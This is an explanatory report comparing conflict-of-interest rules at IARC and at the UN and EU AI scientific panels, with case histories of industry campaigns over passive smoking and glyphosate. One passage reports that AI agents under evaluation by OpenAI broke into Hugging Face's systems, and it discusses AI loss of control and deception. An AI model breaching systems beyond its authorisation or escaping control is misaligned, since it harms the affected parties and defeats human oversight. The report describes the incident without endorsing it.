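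The rule makes sense even if every employee is honest. An employee has a manager, a salary and colleagues whose jobs may depend on the product, and outsiders can't tell whether any of this affected a vote. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for expert panels set up by a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a report however competent the panel is. IARC also loses less knowledge than the complaint implies, because a company can answer the Call for Data, apply to send an observer and supply an Invited Specialist if IARC wants one.

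Academics have interests too, and this complaint is harder to answer. A professor who has argued for twenty years that a chemical is dangerous would lose standing, and perhaps grants, if a Working Group found otherwise. IARC asks about public positions, but it mostly recruits people who have published on the agent, and many of them will have taken a side. The Preamble says decades of experience show that the "overwhelming majority" of members are committed to objective evaluation, citing a 2011 article by Christopher Wild and Vincent Cogliano. Both held senior posts at IARC, so the claim is IARC's opinion of its own experts rather than an independent test.

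There are still good reasons for stricter rules about salaries than about opinions. Nearly everyone who knows a subject well has opinions about it, so a rule against them would leave almost nobody to appoint. Opinions also differ, so IARC can seat a researcher who suspects a chemical beside one who doubts the evidence, whereas the employees of the chemical's manufacturers all stand to gain from the same verdict. An employer can also dismiss an employee who gives the wrong answer. But the argument about differing opinions holds only if IARC recruits people who disagree, and the Preamble directs IARC to consider diversity of views without requiring a balance.

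Paid work for people who sue a manufacturer creates a financial interest, just as a job with the manufacturer does. A scientist who testifies for plaintiffs will probably get more work if courts believe the product causes cancer, and an IARC classification helps persuade them. IARC's declaration covers such payments, but it can only include interests that exist when the expert signs it, and lawyers may hire the expert afterwards because of the finding.

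### Christopher Portier and the glyphosate meeting

The best-known dispute over IARC's conflict rules concerns Christopher Portier, an American statistician and former federal health official. He attended the March 2015 meeting that classified glyphosate, but as an Invited Specialist, a role without a vote, because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. The rules therefore restrict scientists with ties to campaign groups as well as those with ties to industry.

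Soon after the meeting, Portier began paid work for lawyers bringing cancer claims over glyphosate. Critics accused IARC of letting an opponent of the product influence the result. IARC replied that Portier, as an Invited Specialist, had not taken part in the classification. Portier denied that money had shaped his views.

IARC's reply is correct about the vote, but an expert can influence a decision without voting on it. Invited Specialists may join the discussions, and when a group is arguing over how to analyse tumour counts, a respected statistician could have more influence than several voting members. IARC doesn't release drafts, so outsiders can't check whether anything this specialist said changed a grade. The critics still have to explain how one person without a vote persuaded a whole Working Group. His later contract also doesn't show what he expected to earn when he was in Lyon.

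IARC's present restriction on consulting might not prevent a repetition. The Preamble applies it to Working Group members and doesn't mention Invited Specialists. The restriction also ends when the full volume is published, although lawsuits over a product can last for years. IARC could extend it to everyone who joins the discussions and continue it for, say, two years after publication. IARC would then lose some experts who earn their living working for either side in litigation.

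### Who sits on the UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel has no category like IARC's Invited Specialists. It can consult outsiders informally, but experts who work in the industry sit as full members. Oweke counted four members from large American technology companies. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

At least three members besides those four have commercial ties. One is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. Román Orús is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, and Tuka Alhanai, who leads research at a university in Abu Dhabi, is a founding partner of an AI services firm. That makes at least seven of the 40 members, before counting academics who have founded companies. Some members also have official roles at home. The Sberbank director chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission,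 and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

A job title doesn't show that anyone has distorted a finding. The Microsoft employee, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, leads a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments, charities and universities, a role far removed from decisions about when to release a new model. But the list is somewhat at odds with UN Secretary-General António Guterres's assurance, reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), that members would serve independent of any government, company or institution. Members who serve in a personal capacity still depend on their employers for a salary, even though they don't speak for them.

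The United Nations requires members of its Scientific Panel on AI to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that the candidates' declarations were checked before nomination and that safeguards, including recusal (standing aside from a decision), were agreed where necessary. The public can't see the results. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no declarations of individual members' interests when the Panel published its first work in July.

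Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, stress that the missing declarations are not evidence that industry has captured the Panel. They ask the Panel to publish a full declaration for every member and to set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism comes from people who want it to succeed.

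Oweke also points out that in the older climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides the policy on conflicts of interest, while the UN AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and apply the rules themselves. This keeps governments from using the rules to remove inconvenient scientists, but members then set the limits on their own interests.

On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is one newspaper's account of its own investigation, and it doesn't establish that anyone changed a finding. A connection to a company's funder is also usually weaker than a job at the company. But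 the Panel did not publish its members' declarations in the spring, so readers could not compare them with the newspaper's report, and an interest that may have been harmless looks concealed.

### Opinions as an interest

The UN AI Panel also faces the complaint about academics' opinions. Tucker and colleagues observe that the *Preliminary Report* gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They add that these priorities mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Without doubting those members' integrity, they object that the Panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the priorities reflect considered judgement or the members' own preferences.

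Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, is the best-known member with a public position, and has warned for years about AI systems that escape human control. But his colleagues don't simply follow him. In May, the Millennium Project (2026), a network of futures researchers, published a message in which he wrote that members were "much more worried about current harms", the concentration of power and inequality. He reported resistance to more hypothetical risks, and expected the Panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might result.

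Four months later, the UN Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. Members may have changed their minds because of the incident, which would be to their credit, or the co-chair may have won an argument for other reasons. A published record of who disagreed and why would help readers tell which happened.

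Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the framing of the *Preliminary Report* from the opposite direction. He argues that the report's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the models, which makes it harder to hold them accountable. If he is right, the wording helps the companies, even though he thinks the Panel was trying to be neutral. Declarations of interests would not have caught this problem, so the better protection is a membership varied enough that someone objects to such wording.

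### The EU's narrower rule

The EU Scientific Panel's written rules are stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models during their two-year term, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The four big-company employees on the UN AI Panel could not serve on the EU panel while keeping those jobs.

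The Commission had first proposed a broader rule, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quoted in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). Experts were not to have "financial or other interests" in a provider, and the Commission was to select them for "absence of conflict of interest". ICCL saw a contradiction, because officials were also to consider possible conflicts when they assigned experts to tasks, which would be unnecessary if nobody on the panel had any. ICCL wanted the Commission to make anyone with a conflict ineligible.

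The Commission instead resolved the contradiction by no longer requiring candidates to be free of conflicts at selection, while keeping the conflict check for each task. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal publisher's summary, says the change narrows the requirement to independence from providers, and notes that the rule doesn't expressly treat work for think tanks or copyright holders as compromising.

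The final wording excludes a developer's employees and contractors, but owning shares in a developer does not alone disqualify an expert. Nor does it exclude an expert who left a developer the week before the appointment, and it may not exclude a professor whose university, rather than the professor, has a contract with one. The Commission can still reject these candidates because it must also select for impartiality and objectivity, but it has to rely on its own judgement, whereas the draft would have given it a rule.

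The EU relies more heavily on disclosure. Experts must declare any interest that may compromise their independence, or could reasonably be seen to, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration when their circumstances change, and the secretariat must publish it "without undue delay". In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with risks from AI, had asked for a two-week limit. The European Commission now publishes the experts' biographies and declarations as a single document on its website, next to their names.

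Practice varies widely among other bodies. The comparison below draws on Tucker and colleagues for the IPCC and the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU.

| Body | Who can see an expert's declaration |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database |
| EU Scientific Panel | Anyone, in a document on the Commission's website |
| IARC | Anyone, as a summary before the meeting and in the published volume |
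| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence |
| UN AI Panel | Not the public, as of July 2026 |

Experts may tell a confidential review committee more than they would tell the press, and those from countries where the government punishes critics may have good reasons to keep some affiliations private. But if the review is confidential, the public has to trust the committee. The climate panel has a standing committee that people can hold responsible, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to set one up. They also argue that a body that warns about concentrated power in AI should choose one of the more open approaches.

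### How scarce are independent experts?

The usual argument for seating company employees is that few other people understand the most advanced systems. Developers hold much of the information about their models, and Oweke reports that industry funds AI research heavily. The Future of Life Institute likewise told the Commission that expertise on advanced AI risks was scarce worldwide, so seats should stay open to experts from outside Europe.

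But the recruitment figures make a general shortage of experts hard to believe. The UN received more than 2,600 applications for 40 seats, about 65 for each. The EU filled all 60 of its seats under a rule that barred providers' employees. Most of its experts work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. Many of the UN applicants were probably unqualified, and panel membership doesn't prove that someone knows how a leading laboratory trains its models. Still, the figures suggest that any shortage is limited to certain kinds of knowledge, such as how to run a very large training project or how well a company's misuse filters work in practice. A body can obtain that knowledge without giving a vote to the people who have it.

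An expert can be independent of companies and still have ties to governments and other AI bodies. Kahl traces the overlapping roles of Bengio, who also sits on the EU Scientific Panel and so has served on all three AI bodies. In April 2025, the British government gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, to support his work as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded.

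The government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects receive grants, and that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. It didn't say what interests board members had declared or whether any had stood aside. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not allegations against Bengio, and argues that each institution checked its own decision without showing that it had considered how the roles interact. An assessment body could reduce the problem by asking experts to list every advisory post and grant, including those from governments, on one form.

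### What each safeguard would cost

Four measures could let an AI body use people with industry ties while limiting their influence. Each deals with a different kind of tie.

*Disclosure thresholds* suit researchers who receive some industry money but don't depend on it. Suppose a developer gives two university laboratories $50,000 each in free computing. That is 1% of a $5 million budget but half of a $100,000 one, and the researcher who runs the smaller laboratory has far more reason to avoid offending the donor. A body could require experts to declare every gift but restrict only those who get more than, say, 5% of their funding from companies with a stake in the assessment.

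A ban on all industry money would be simpler, but it would exclude a great many academics. It might even exclude Bengio, since Kahl reports that the Alignment Project's £27 million came from government, industry and charitable partners. A threshold for industry money would keep these people and lose almost no expertise. However, any figure is arbitrary, and donors can stay just below it. Shares need a stricter rule, because the finding may change their value and an expert can usually sell them before joining.

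*Cooling-off periods* deal with people who move between companies and panels. The EU's ban on working for a provider covers only the term of office, so an expert could leave a developer one week, join the panel the next and return two years later. A waiting period before appointment would weaken old loyalties, but knowledge in this field dates quickly. Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview with a successor after about two months, so someone who left a laboratory two years ago may know little about its current methods.

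The panel loses less knowledge if the waiting period comes after service, because experts arrive with up-to-date knowledge and give up only a future job. This also addresses the gap that the Portier case exposed. However, it could make recruitment harder, since a young researcher may refuse a part-time seat that rules out the best-paid employers in the field for a year or two. A narrower restriction, on paid work about the systems or companies the expert helped to assess, would deter fewer people.

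*Recusal by topic* works best when the topic is narrow. IARC assesses one agent or a few related ones at a time, so a scientist with a conflict over talc can still judge something else. The UN AI Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident was about as narrow. An employee of Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, could have stood aside, and so could employees of rivals such as Google DeepMind and Meta, who might gain from a harsh verdict. The Panel would have lost three of its 40 members for one document.

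The annual report covers seven domains, and a large technology company has an interest in nearly all of them. Employees who recused themselves from all the affected domains would have so little work left that their membership would be pointless, while those who recused themselves from fewer would still be judging their employer's business.

The effect of recusal also depends on how a body counts votes. The EU Scientific Panel needs a simple majority of its members, or 31 of 60, to send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model. If ten experts recuse themselves but still count as members, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. If they don't count, it needs 26. Counting them makes each recusal work like a vote against the alert, so an expert with ties to the developer could help the developer by recusing themselves. The regulation leaves voting rules to the panel's rules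 of procedure, which should exclude recused members from the total.

A role like IARC's Invited Specialist suits current employees of developers. If the UN AI Panel had used it from the start, the four employees of large American companies could have explained how their industry trains and tests models, while 36 voting members drew the conclusions. The UN could also have filled the four seats with other applicants. Some employees might decline an invitation that carries no vote, and the panel would lose both their information and their judgement when members disagree over what a test result means.

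The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise while governments were still negotiating the Panel. Developers and other firms would sit on an industry advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. The cap limits industry's votes, but three experts could still dominate a small group if the others know less about the subject. The EU keeps companies at a greater distance than the proposed council would. Its experts can ask for public hearings with companies and other interested parties, and the Commission publishes who took part and what the hearing concluded.

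Taking away insiders' votes solves less of the problem in AI than in cancer research, because outsiders have fewer ways to check what insiders tell them. If a manufacturer's toxicologist misdescribes a rat study, other members of the Working Group can usually read it, but an AI panel may have nothing to read when a developer's engineer says that a filter stops nearly all misuse. An employee has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement, so the panel may hear only what the company is willing to reveal.

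A sensible default for an AI body is to let developers' current employees speak but not vote, and to let academics with modest industry funding vote if they publish their interests. The body should also not base any finding on an insider's word alone. Members could use an engineer's claim about a filter to decide what to ask for, but before relying on the claim they would need test results that someone outside the company can examine.

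## How have companies fought IARC's findings?

Companies have no vote on IARC's findings, but they can try to influence the research it reviews, the rules for weighing that research, the agency's budget, or what the public hears afterwards. Companies tried all of these in two campaigns, one over passive smoking in the 1990s and one over the weedkiller glyphosate since 2015. In both, lawsuits made internal company documents public, so outsiders can compare what the companies planned with what they achieved.

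### The passive smoking study

In 1988 IARC began a study of lung cancer in people who had never smoked, as original research separate from its Monographs. Researchers at 12 centres in seven European countries interviewed 650 people with lung cancer and 1,542 without it about their exposure to other people's smoke. American authorities were already using a 1992 government risk assessment to justify workplace smoking bans, and an industry document warned that IARC's result could be a "political bombshell in Europe".

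In April 2000, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco, described in *The Lancet* what the industry did next, using company documents that became public through a US court settlement in 1998. A committee of experts convened by the World Health Organization also went through the records and interviewed the study's coordinator, Paolo Boffetta. Its report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), gives the fuller account.

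In 1993, the American cigarette maker Philip Morris aimed to delay IARC's study, influence the wording of its conclusions, stop regulators from using them, and limit their effect on governments, employers and the public. Six companies joined a task force to carry this out. According to The Independent, Philip Morris planned in 1994 to spend $2 million on the campaign and up to $4 million on research, a total of up to three times the $2 million that IARC's study cost over ten years.

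### Donors, scientists and rules of evidence

The companies first considered pressing the 16 countries that then funded IARC to cut off the money, but concluded that the possibility of influence was "extremely limited". They also hoped that IARC's new director, Paul Kleihues, would listen to them because his budget was tight, but gave up on this when they learned that he strongly opposed smoking.

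The tobacco companies got further with the scientists running the study, whom they approached through consultants who often concealed that the companies were paying them. One document lists contacts made or planned in five of the eight participating countries. The companies learned a good deal about the study's design and obtained some preliminary results that IARC had meant to keep confidential.

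The consultants wanted the researchers to lower their estimate in case some people who said they had never smoked were lying. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so the researchers would have blamed these people's cancers on their spouses' smoke. The concern was reasonable, but the researchers examined it, found that the error was very small, and made no correction. An error in the opposite direction got less attention. Some people in the "unexposed" group had probably breathed smoke elsewhere, which would make passive smoking look safer than it is. Boffetta accepted that this might have lowered the estimate.

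Meanwhile, the tobacco industry paid for its own research, including 15 studies of smoke exposure in cities around the world. One company's account of Philip Morris's plans describes lawyers filtering research proposals to remove sensitive subjects. In a chapter on the industry's history, the European Environment Agency likewise concludes that lawyers and executives, not scientists, controlled the design, conduct and publication of such research.

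In the most ambitious effort, Philip Morris tried to change what counts as evidence by promoting a code of "Good Epidemiology Practices". UCSF (2001), Ong and Glantz's university, reported that IARC's study was a particular target. The tobacco companies hoped the code would include a rule that governments should ignore any relative risk below 2, which means that an exposure less than doubles the risk of a disease. That rule would have excluded almost all the research linking passive smoking to lung cancer, as well as the 18% increase in risk for processed meat.

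The proposal has a sound basis, because a small error in a study can create a small apparent risk more easily than a large one. But a fixed cut-off ignores how many people face the risk. If 10 in 1,000 people who have never smoked get lung cancer, a 16% increase from passive smoking would add 1.6 cases per 1,000 people, or 16,000 among ten million. The companies abandoned the plan once they realised that epidemiologists would not accept the cut-off. They also feared that stricter standards would produce better studies, which might do the industry more harm than good.

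### How a 16% increase became "no risk"

In April 1996 the companies rehearsed their response to the study by simulating its release. But IARC gave them an easier opportunity in 1998, when it published a short summary in its biennial report before the full paper appeared in a journal.

The summary estimated that people married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer (relative risk 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.44). The data were compatible with anything from a 7% decrease to a 44% increase. Because that range includes no difference in risk, the result was not statistically significant. The figures for smoke at work were almost the same.

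British American Tobacco (BAT) told the press that the study had shown the risk to be "either non-existent or too small to be measured at a meaningful level". On 8 March 1998 the *Sunday Telegraph* ran the headline "Passive smoking doesn't cause cancer – official". The newspaper also said that passive smoking might even protect people, and accused WHO of withholding the study. According to *The Independent*, BAT had leaked the story to the *Sunday Telegraph*, apparently without revealing the 16% figure.

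The study was too small to rule out chance, but that does not mean it showed there was no risk. On the published figures, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18 times in 100 if passive smoking were harmless. The study would have needed roughly 1,400 people with lung cancer for the same estimate of 1.16 to reach statistical significance. IARC had planned for about 1,000, so the study would probably have fallen short even at its full planned size. Earlier studies had found similar increases, which makes chance a much less likely explanation than it would be for a single study.

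WHO was poorly prepared to explain this because its own tobacco programme hadn't known the summary was coming out. It published a response the next day titled "Passive smoking does cause lung cancer, do not let them fool you", but newspapers in Europe, the United States, Australia and Brazil had already run similar stories or went on to do so. In Bangladesh, BAT sent the article to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements. The full paper appeared in October, seven months after the headline.

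The committee concluded that the industry had failed to change the study but had very likely misled the public. The first conclusion is well supported, since the researchers rejected the correction the industry wanted. The second is based on press coverage, because nobody measured what readers believed before and after.

An advisory group recommended a Monograph on passive smoking in 1993, but IARC didn't take it up. The committee found no evidence that the industry was responsible. Boffetta thought the subject might have seemed less urgent because a 1986 Monograph on tobacco had already concluded that passive smoking carries some cancer risk. An IARC Working Group eventually put passive smoking in Group 1 in 2002, but the industry kept funding research that found otherwise. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Study on Secondhand Smoke is Based on Flawed Science* (2003) criticised an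 industry-funded paper that claimed to find no link, and named IARC first among the bodies that had concluded the opposite.

### Why IARC put glyphosate in Group 2A

In March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met in Lyon to review five pesticides, including glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup. They published a summary in *The Lancet Oncology* on 20 March.

IARC's working group graded the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans as limited. Case-control studies in the United States, Canada and Sweden had found more non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, among people who used glyphosate at work. When the group combined the studies, it found a relative risk of 1.3 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65). But a large American study that followed farmers over time found no significant increase, and the group couldn't rule out bias or other causes.

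IARC's working group graded the animal evidence as sufficient, mainly because of tumours in mice, and found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage genes and cause oxidative stress. Under the rules in force in 2015, limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals put a substance in Group 2A. If the group had graded the animal evidence as limited, glyphosate would normally have gone into Group 2B, so the classification depended heavily on a few mouse studies.

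### Why other agencies disagreed

Three other official bodies reached more reassuring conclusions.

| Body | Main question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate, alone or in products, cause cancer? | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 2015 | Is pure glyphosate a cancer hazard? | Unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard |
| Joint WHO/FAO pesticide meeting, 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | Unlikely to pose a risk through the diet |
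| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2017 draft and 2020 decision | Is glyphosate likely to cause cancer, and are its approved uses safe? | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |

IARC assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer, while the joint meeting of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization assessed the risk from glyphosate in food. Someone who sprays fields for a living takes in far more glyphosate than someone who eats bread made from the wheat. Both bodies could be right if glyphosate can cause cancer at high exposures and food contains too little to matter.

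This explanation doesn't apply to EFSA, which also judged the hazard. EFSA pointed out that it had assessed pure glyphosate, while IARC had also considered products with other ingredients, some possibly more toxic. That accounts for some of the difference, especially in the human studies, because farmers use the products rather than pure glyphosate. But the two bodies also disagreed about pure glyphosate. The main animal studies used it, and IARC found strong evidence of gene damage from both it and the products.

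In a 1983 mouse study, for example, no kidney carcinomas appeared in the untreated males or in those on the lowest dose. One of 50 males on the middle dose had such a tumour, as did two of 50 on the highest. Chance alone would produce a difference like the one between the highest-dose and untreated groups about one time in four. IARC instead gave weight to a test of whether tumours became more common as the dose rose across all the groups, which was statistically significant. It also considered the tumours important because they are rare in these mice.

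EFSA accepted that some studies showed such trends but discounted them because comparisons between individual groups weren't significant, the doses were very high, and other mouse studies did not consistently show the same tumours. The EPA cited the kidney tumours in this study when it called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985. In 1991, after pathologists had looked at the slides again, it moved glyphosate to its most reassuring category.

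The agencies also used partly different evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies, whereas regulators also had confidential reports from manufacturers. We can't measure exactly how much each difference contributed, but the agencies' different questions explain most of IARC's disagreement with the joint meeting and much less of its disagreement with EFSA and the EPA. Those two differed from IARC mainly on which studies to trust and how much weight to give a weak trend in animals.

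The joint meeting's process was also open to criticism. Alan Boobis, who chaired it in 2016, wrote the attack on hazard classes published that year and held an unpaid post at a scientific institute funded partly by industry. He and the World Health Organization (WHO) denied any conflict of interest. The joint meeting had missed a serious conflict before. WHO's tobacco committee found that an industry group had secretly paid a temporary adviser nearly $100,000 in the early 1990s while he helped the joint meeting review pesticides used on tobacco. The committee couldn't establish whether he had affected the outcome.

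Federal judges threw out the EPA's conclusion on glyphosate in 2022, partly because the agency hadn't followed its own cancer guidelines, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). The campaign group takes this as evidence that industry corrupted the review. The judges' criticism of the EPA's reasoning doesn't prove corruption or that glyphosate causes cancer.

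### What Monsanto prepared

Monsanto began planning before IARC reached a verdict. Emails released in the Roundup lawsuits show that William Heydens, a company scientist, warned colleagues in October 2014 that Monsanto was vulnerable on the studies of humans and possibly on the other evidence IARC would consider. In February 2015, about a week before IARC's meeting, staff drew up a plan that assumed a Group 2B classification and treated 2A as possible but less likely. One of its headings was "orchestrate outcry" over the decision.

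Companies normally prepare for bad news, and Monsanto was entitled to say publicly that it thought IARC was wrong, but hiding its part in the outcry is harder to defend. In March 2015 Henry Miller, an academic and regular columnist, criticised IARC in *Forbes* under his own name. Emails later showed that Monsanto had supplied a draft that closely resembled the published article. *Forbes* removed his articles from its website in 2017 because he hadn't disclosed Monsanto's involvement. The same records document the company's hidden role in a scientific review of glyphosate.

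Monsanto's observer at the Lyon meeting, the British epidemiologist Tom Sorahan, emailed the company afterwards that the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines and that the experts had been willing to answer his comments. Monsanto still demanded that WHO correct or retract the finding, objecting to how the group had selected and interpreted studies. A properly run meeting could still have selected or interpreted studies badly, but Sorahan's email makes it difficult to argue that IARC broke its own rules.

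Monsanto's lawyers also sought emails and drafts from American members of the Working Group. IARC regarded the drafts as confidential and its own property, so it advised its experts not to hand them over, and critics accused it of secrecy. Lawyers defending a company against cancer claims have a legitimate interest in how experts reached a finding that the other side relies on. But the experts were unpaid, and scientists who see colleagues spend months answering legal demands may decline to join a future Working Group.

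### The publicity campaign and Congress

In January 2017 the American Chemistry Council launched the Campaign for Accuracy in Public Health Research, which aimed to change IARC's whole Monographs programme. The campaign blamed IARC for misleading headlines about food, jobs and everyday products, and demanded more openness and attention to real risk. Chemical companies had a commercial interest in the campaign, but some of its complaints were reasonable, such as the lack of outside reviewers.

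The dispute reached the US House Science Committee later that year. In October, Reuters compared a draft of the animal chapter with the published version and found ten changes that removed or replaced statements that glyphosate had not caused tumours. On 1 November the committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, wrote to IARC's director, Christopher Wild, asking for an explanation and the names of possible witnesses. A second letter in December warned that Congress might reconsider American funding if IARC did not cooperate.

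Wild replied that drafts are meant to be changed, and that Working Group members had debated and revised this one together. IARC added that much of the deleted text came from a review article with an author from Monsanto. The article summarised confidential company studies, and the group decided it contained too little data for them to check its conclusions. This is a good explanation for the deletions, but outsiders cannot check it because IARC keeps its drafts confidential.

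Wild declined to appear before the committee and invited its members to visit Lyon instead. The committee held the hearing on 6 February 2018. The witnesses included an EPA official, a retired government statistician who criticised IARC's handling of the animal data, a former employee of the pesticide maker Syngenta, and a scientist from an environmental group who defended IARC. The same day, the committee's Democrats published a report, based on the released emails, on Monsanto's efforts to influence the science.

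Wild had good reason to stay away. IARC answers to all its member states, and a director who testified whenever one parliament disliked a finding would soon have to do the same for others. But his absence let the committee's majority present its case without IARC there to answer it. A written reply reaches fewer people than a hearing. WHO had already met a similar problem in 1998, when its press release reached fewer people than the headline it was answering.

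IARC did not change the classification. The United States kept taking part in the agency long after the hearing, until it broke with IARC in 2026.

### Bayer's case

Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that Roundup causes cancer. It argues that regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have examined far more data than IARC did and have repeatedly found glyphosate safe when people use it as directed. It also points to newer results from the study of farm workers, which were unpublished when IARC reviewed glyphosate in 2015 and show no overall link with lymphoma. It says the plaintiffs' lawyers quote a few emails out of context from millions of pages.

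The agreement among regulators is Bayer's best argument, but it is weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests because they relied on many of the same company studies. The emails are damaging evidence about Monsanto's conduct, but they can't show whether glyphosate causes cancer, because a company can behave badly even when its product is safe.

### The lawsuits up to December 2026

The first jury to hear a Roundup case awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million in 2018, which judges later cut to $20.5 million. In 2020 Bayer announced settlements worth up to $10.9 billion, but new claims kept coming.

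John Durnell's case decided how far those claims could go. He blamed Roundup for his non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because Monsanto had not warned users about cancer (IRMI). The US Supreme Court overturned the verdict on 25 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the claim would force Monsanto to add a cancer warning that federal pesticide law doesn't require (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan were in the majority, while Justice Gorsuch joined Justice Jackson's dissent (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*).

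Larry Ebner of the Atlantic Legal Foundation calls the ruling a victory for "sound science" and says, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (Ebner, 2026), that it effectively ends all unresolved lawsuits over the missing warning. However, the justices interpreted a law on pesticide labels and did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. They also made the EPA's opinion more important by tying the warning to what the agency requires. If the EPA ever requires a cancer warning, Bayer will no longer be able to use this argument to avoid one.

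On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement of up to $7.25 billion, which Bayer will pay over two decades. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on age, illness and use of the product. The settlement also covers Roundup users who develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the future. Some of the patients' lawyers consider the payments too small, but others accepted them because the Supreme Court had made it more likely that their clients would otherwise get nothing. The judge thought that Bayer might have filed for bankruptcy protection if he had rejected the settlement. Objectors could still appeal.

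Bayer has won the legal argument but is still paying billions. It has changed the formula of the Roundup it sells to American households and has considered withdrawing the product from American farms. IARC ordered none of this, and its classification has not changed since 2015.

### The reviews of November 2026

In the same week as the settlement, scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), released two reviews of glyphosate and a summary. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026), a Washington Post story, reports that the review of human studies found an association between glyphosate and blood cancers, and that the review of laboratory animal studies found that glyphosate caused several types of tumour.

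Supporters of IARC's finding saw this as confirmation. Cynthia Curl, a public health professor quoted in the story, said the reviews essentially showed sufficient evidence in animals and "probable evidence in humans". In *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, Gillam (2026) reported that experts believe the findings undermine the EPA's position.

Campaigners and their critics both acknowledge that the reviews contain no new experiments or surveys, but the critics give this more weight. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, argues that the evidence has barely changed in years. The only recent animal study the reviewers identified, from 2025, found tumours mostly at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 100 times the intake that EFSA considers acceptable. According to the newsletter, the two best human studies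 of non-Hodgkin lymphoma show no association with glyphosate, and the weaker ones have conflicting results.

Health Nerd treats a confidence interval that includes 1 as a sign of no increase in risk, the same shortcut BAT took in 1998. The argument is still stronger here than it was for tobacco, because the passive smoking studies mostly agreed with one another and these studies do not.

The reviewers reported a positive association between glyphosate and cancer in people but wrote that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out", because different studies found increases in different types of lymphoma. They wrote in their summary that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" and that the effects were generally small and not always repeated. Their reading of the human studies fits the Working Group's 2015 grade of *limited*. The reviews therefore support IARC's reading of the evidence but do not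 strengthen the case against glyphosate.

A new review of old studies can still be useful because it shows whether a second group of scientists, using explicit rules, reads the evidence as the first did. The Center for Biological Diversity attributes the disagreement between NIH and the EPA to the rules each used. But the NIH reviewers also worked under political pressure, this time in the opposite direction. NIH is part of the department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who helped sue Monsanto over Roundup before he took office and has since directed large sums to glyphosate research. Nothing published so far shows that he influenced the reviewers, and their cautious wording suggests they did not simply write what his supporters wanted.

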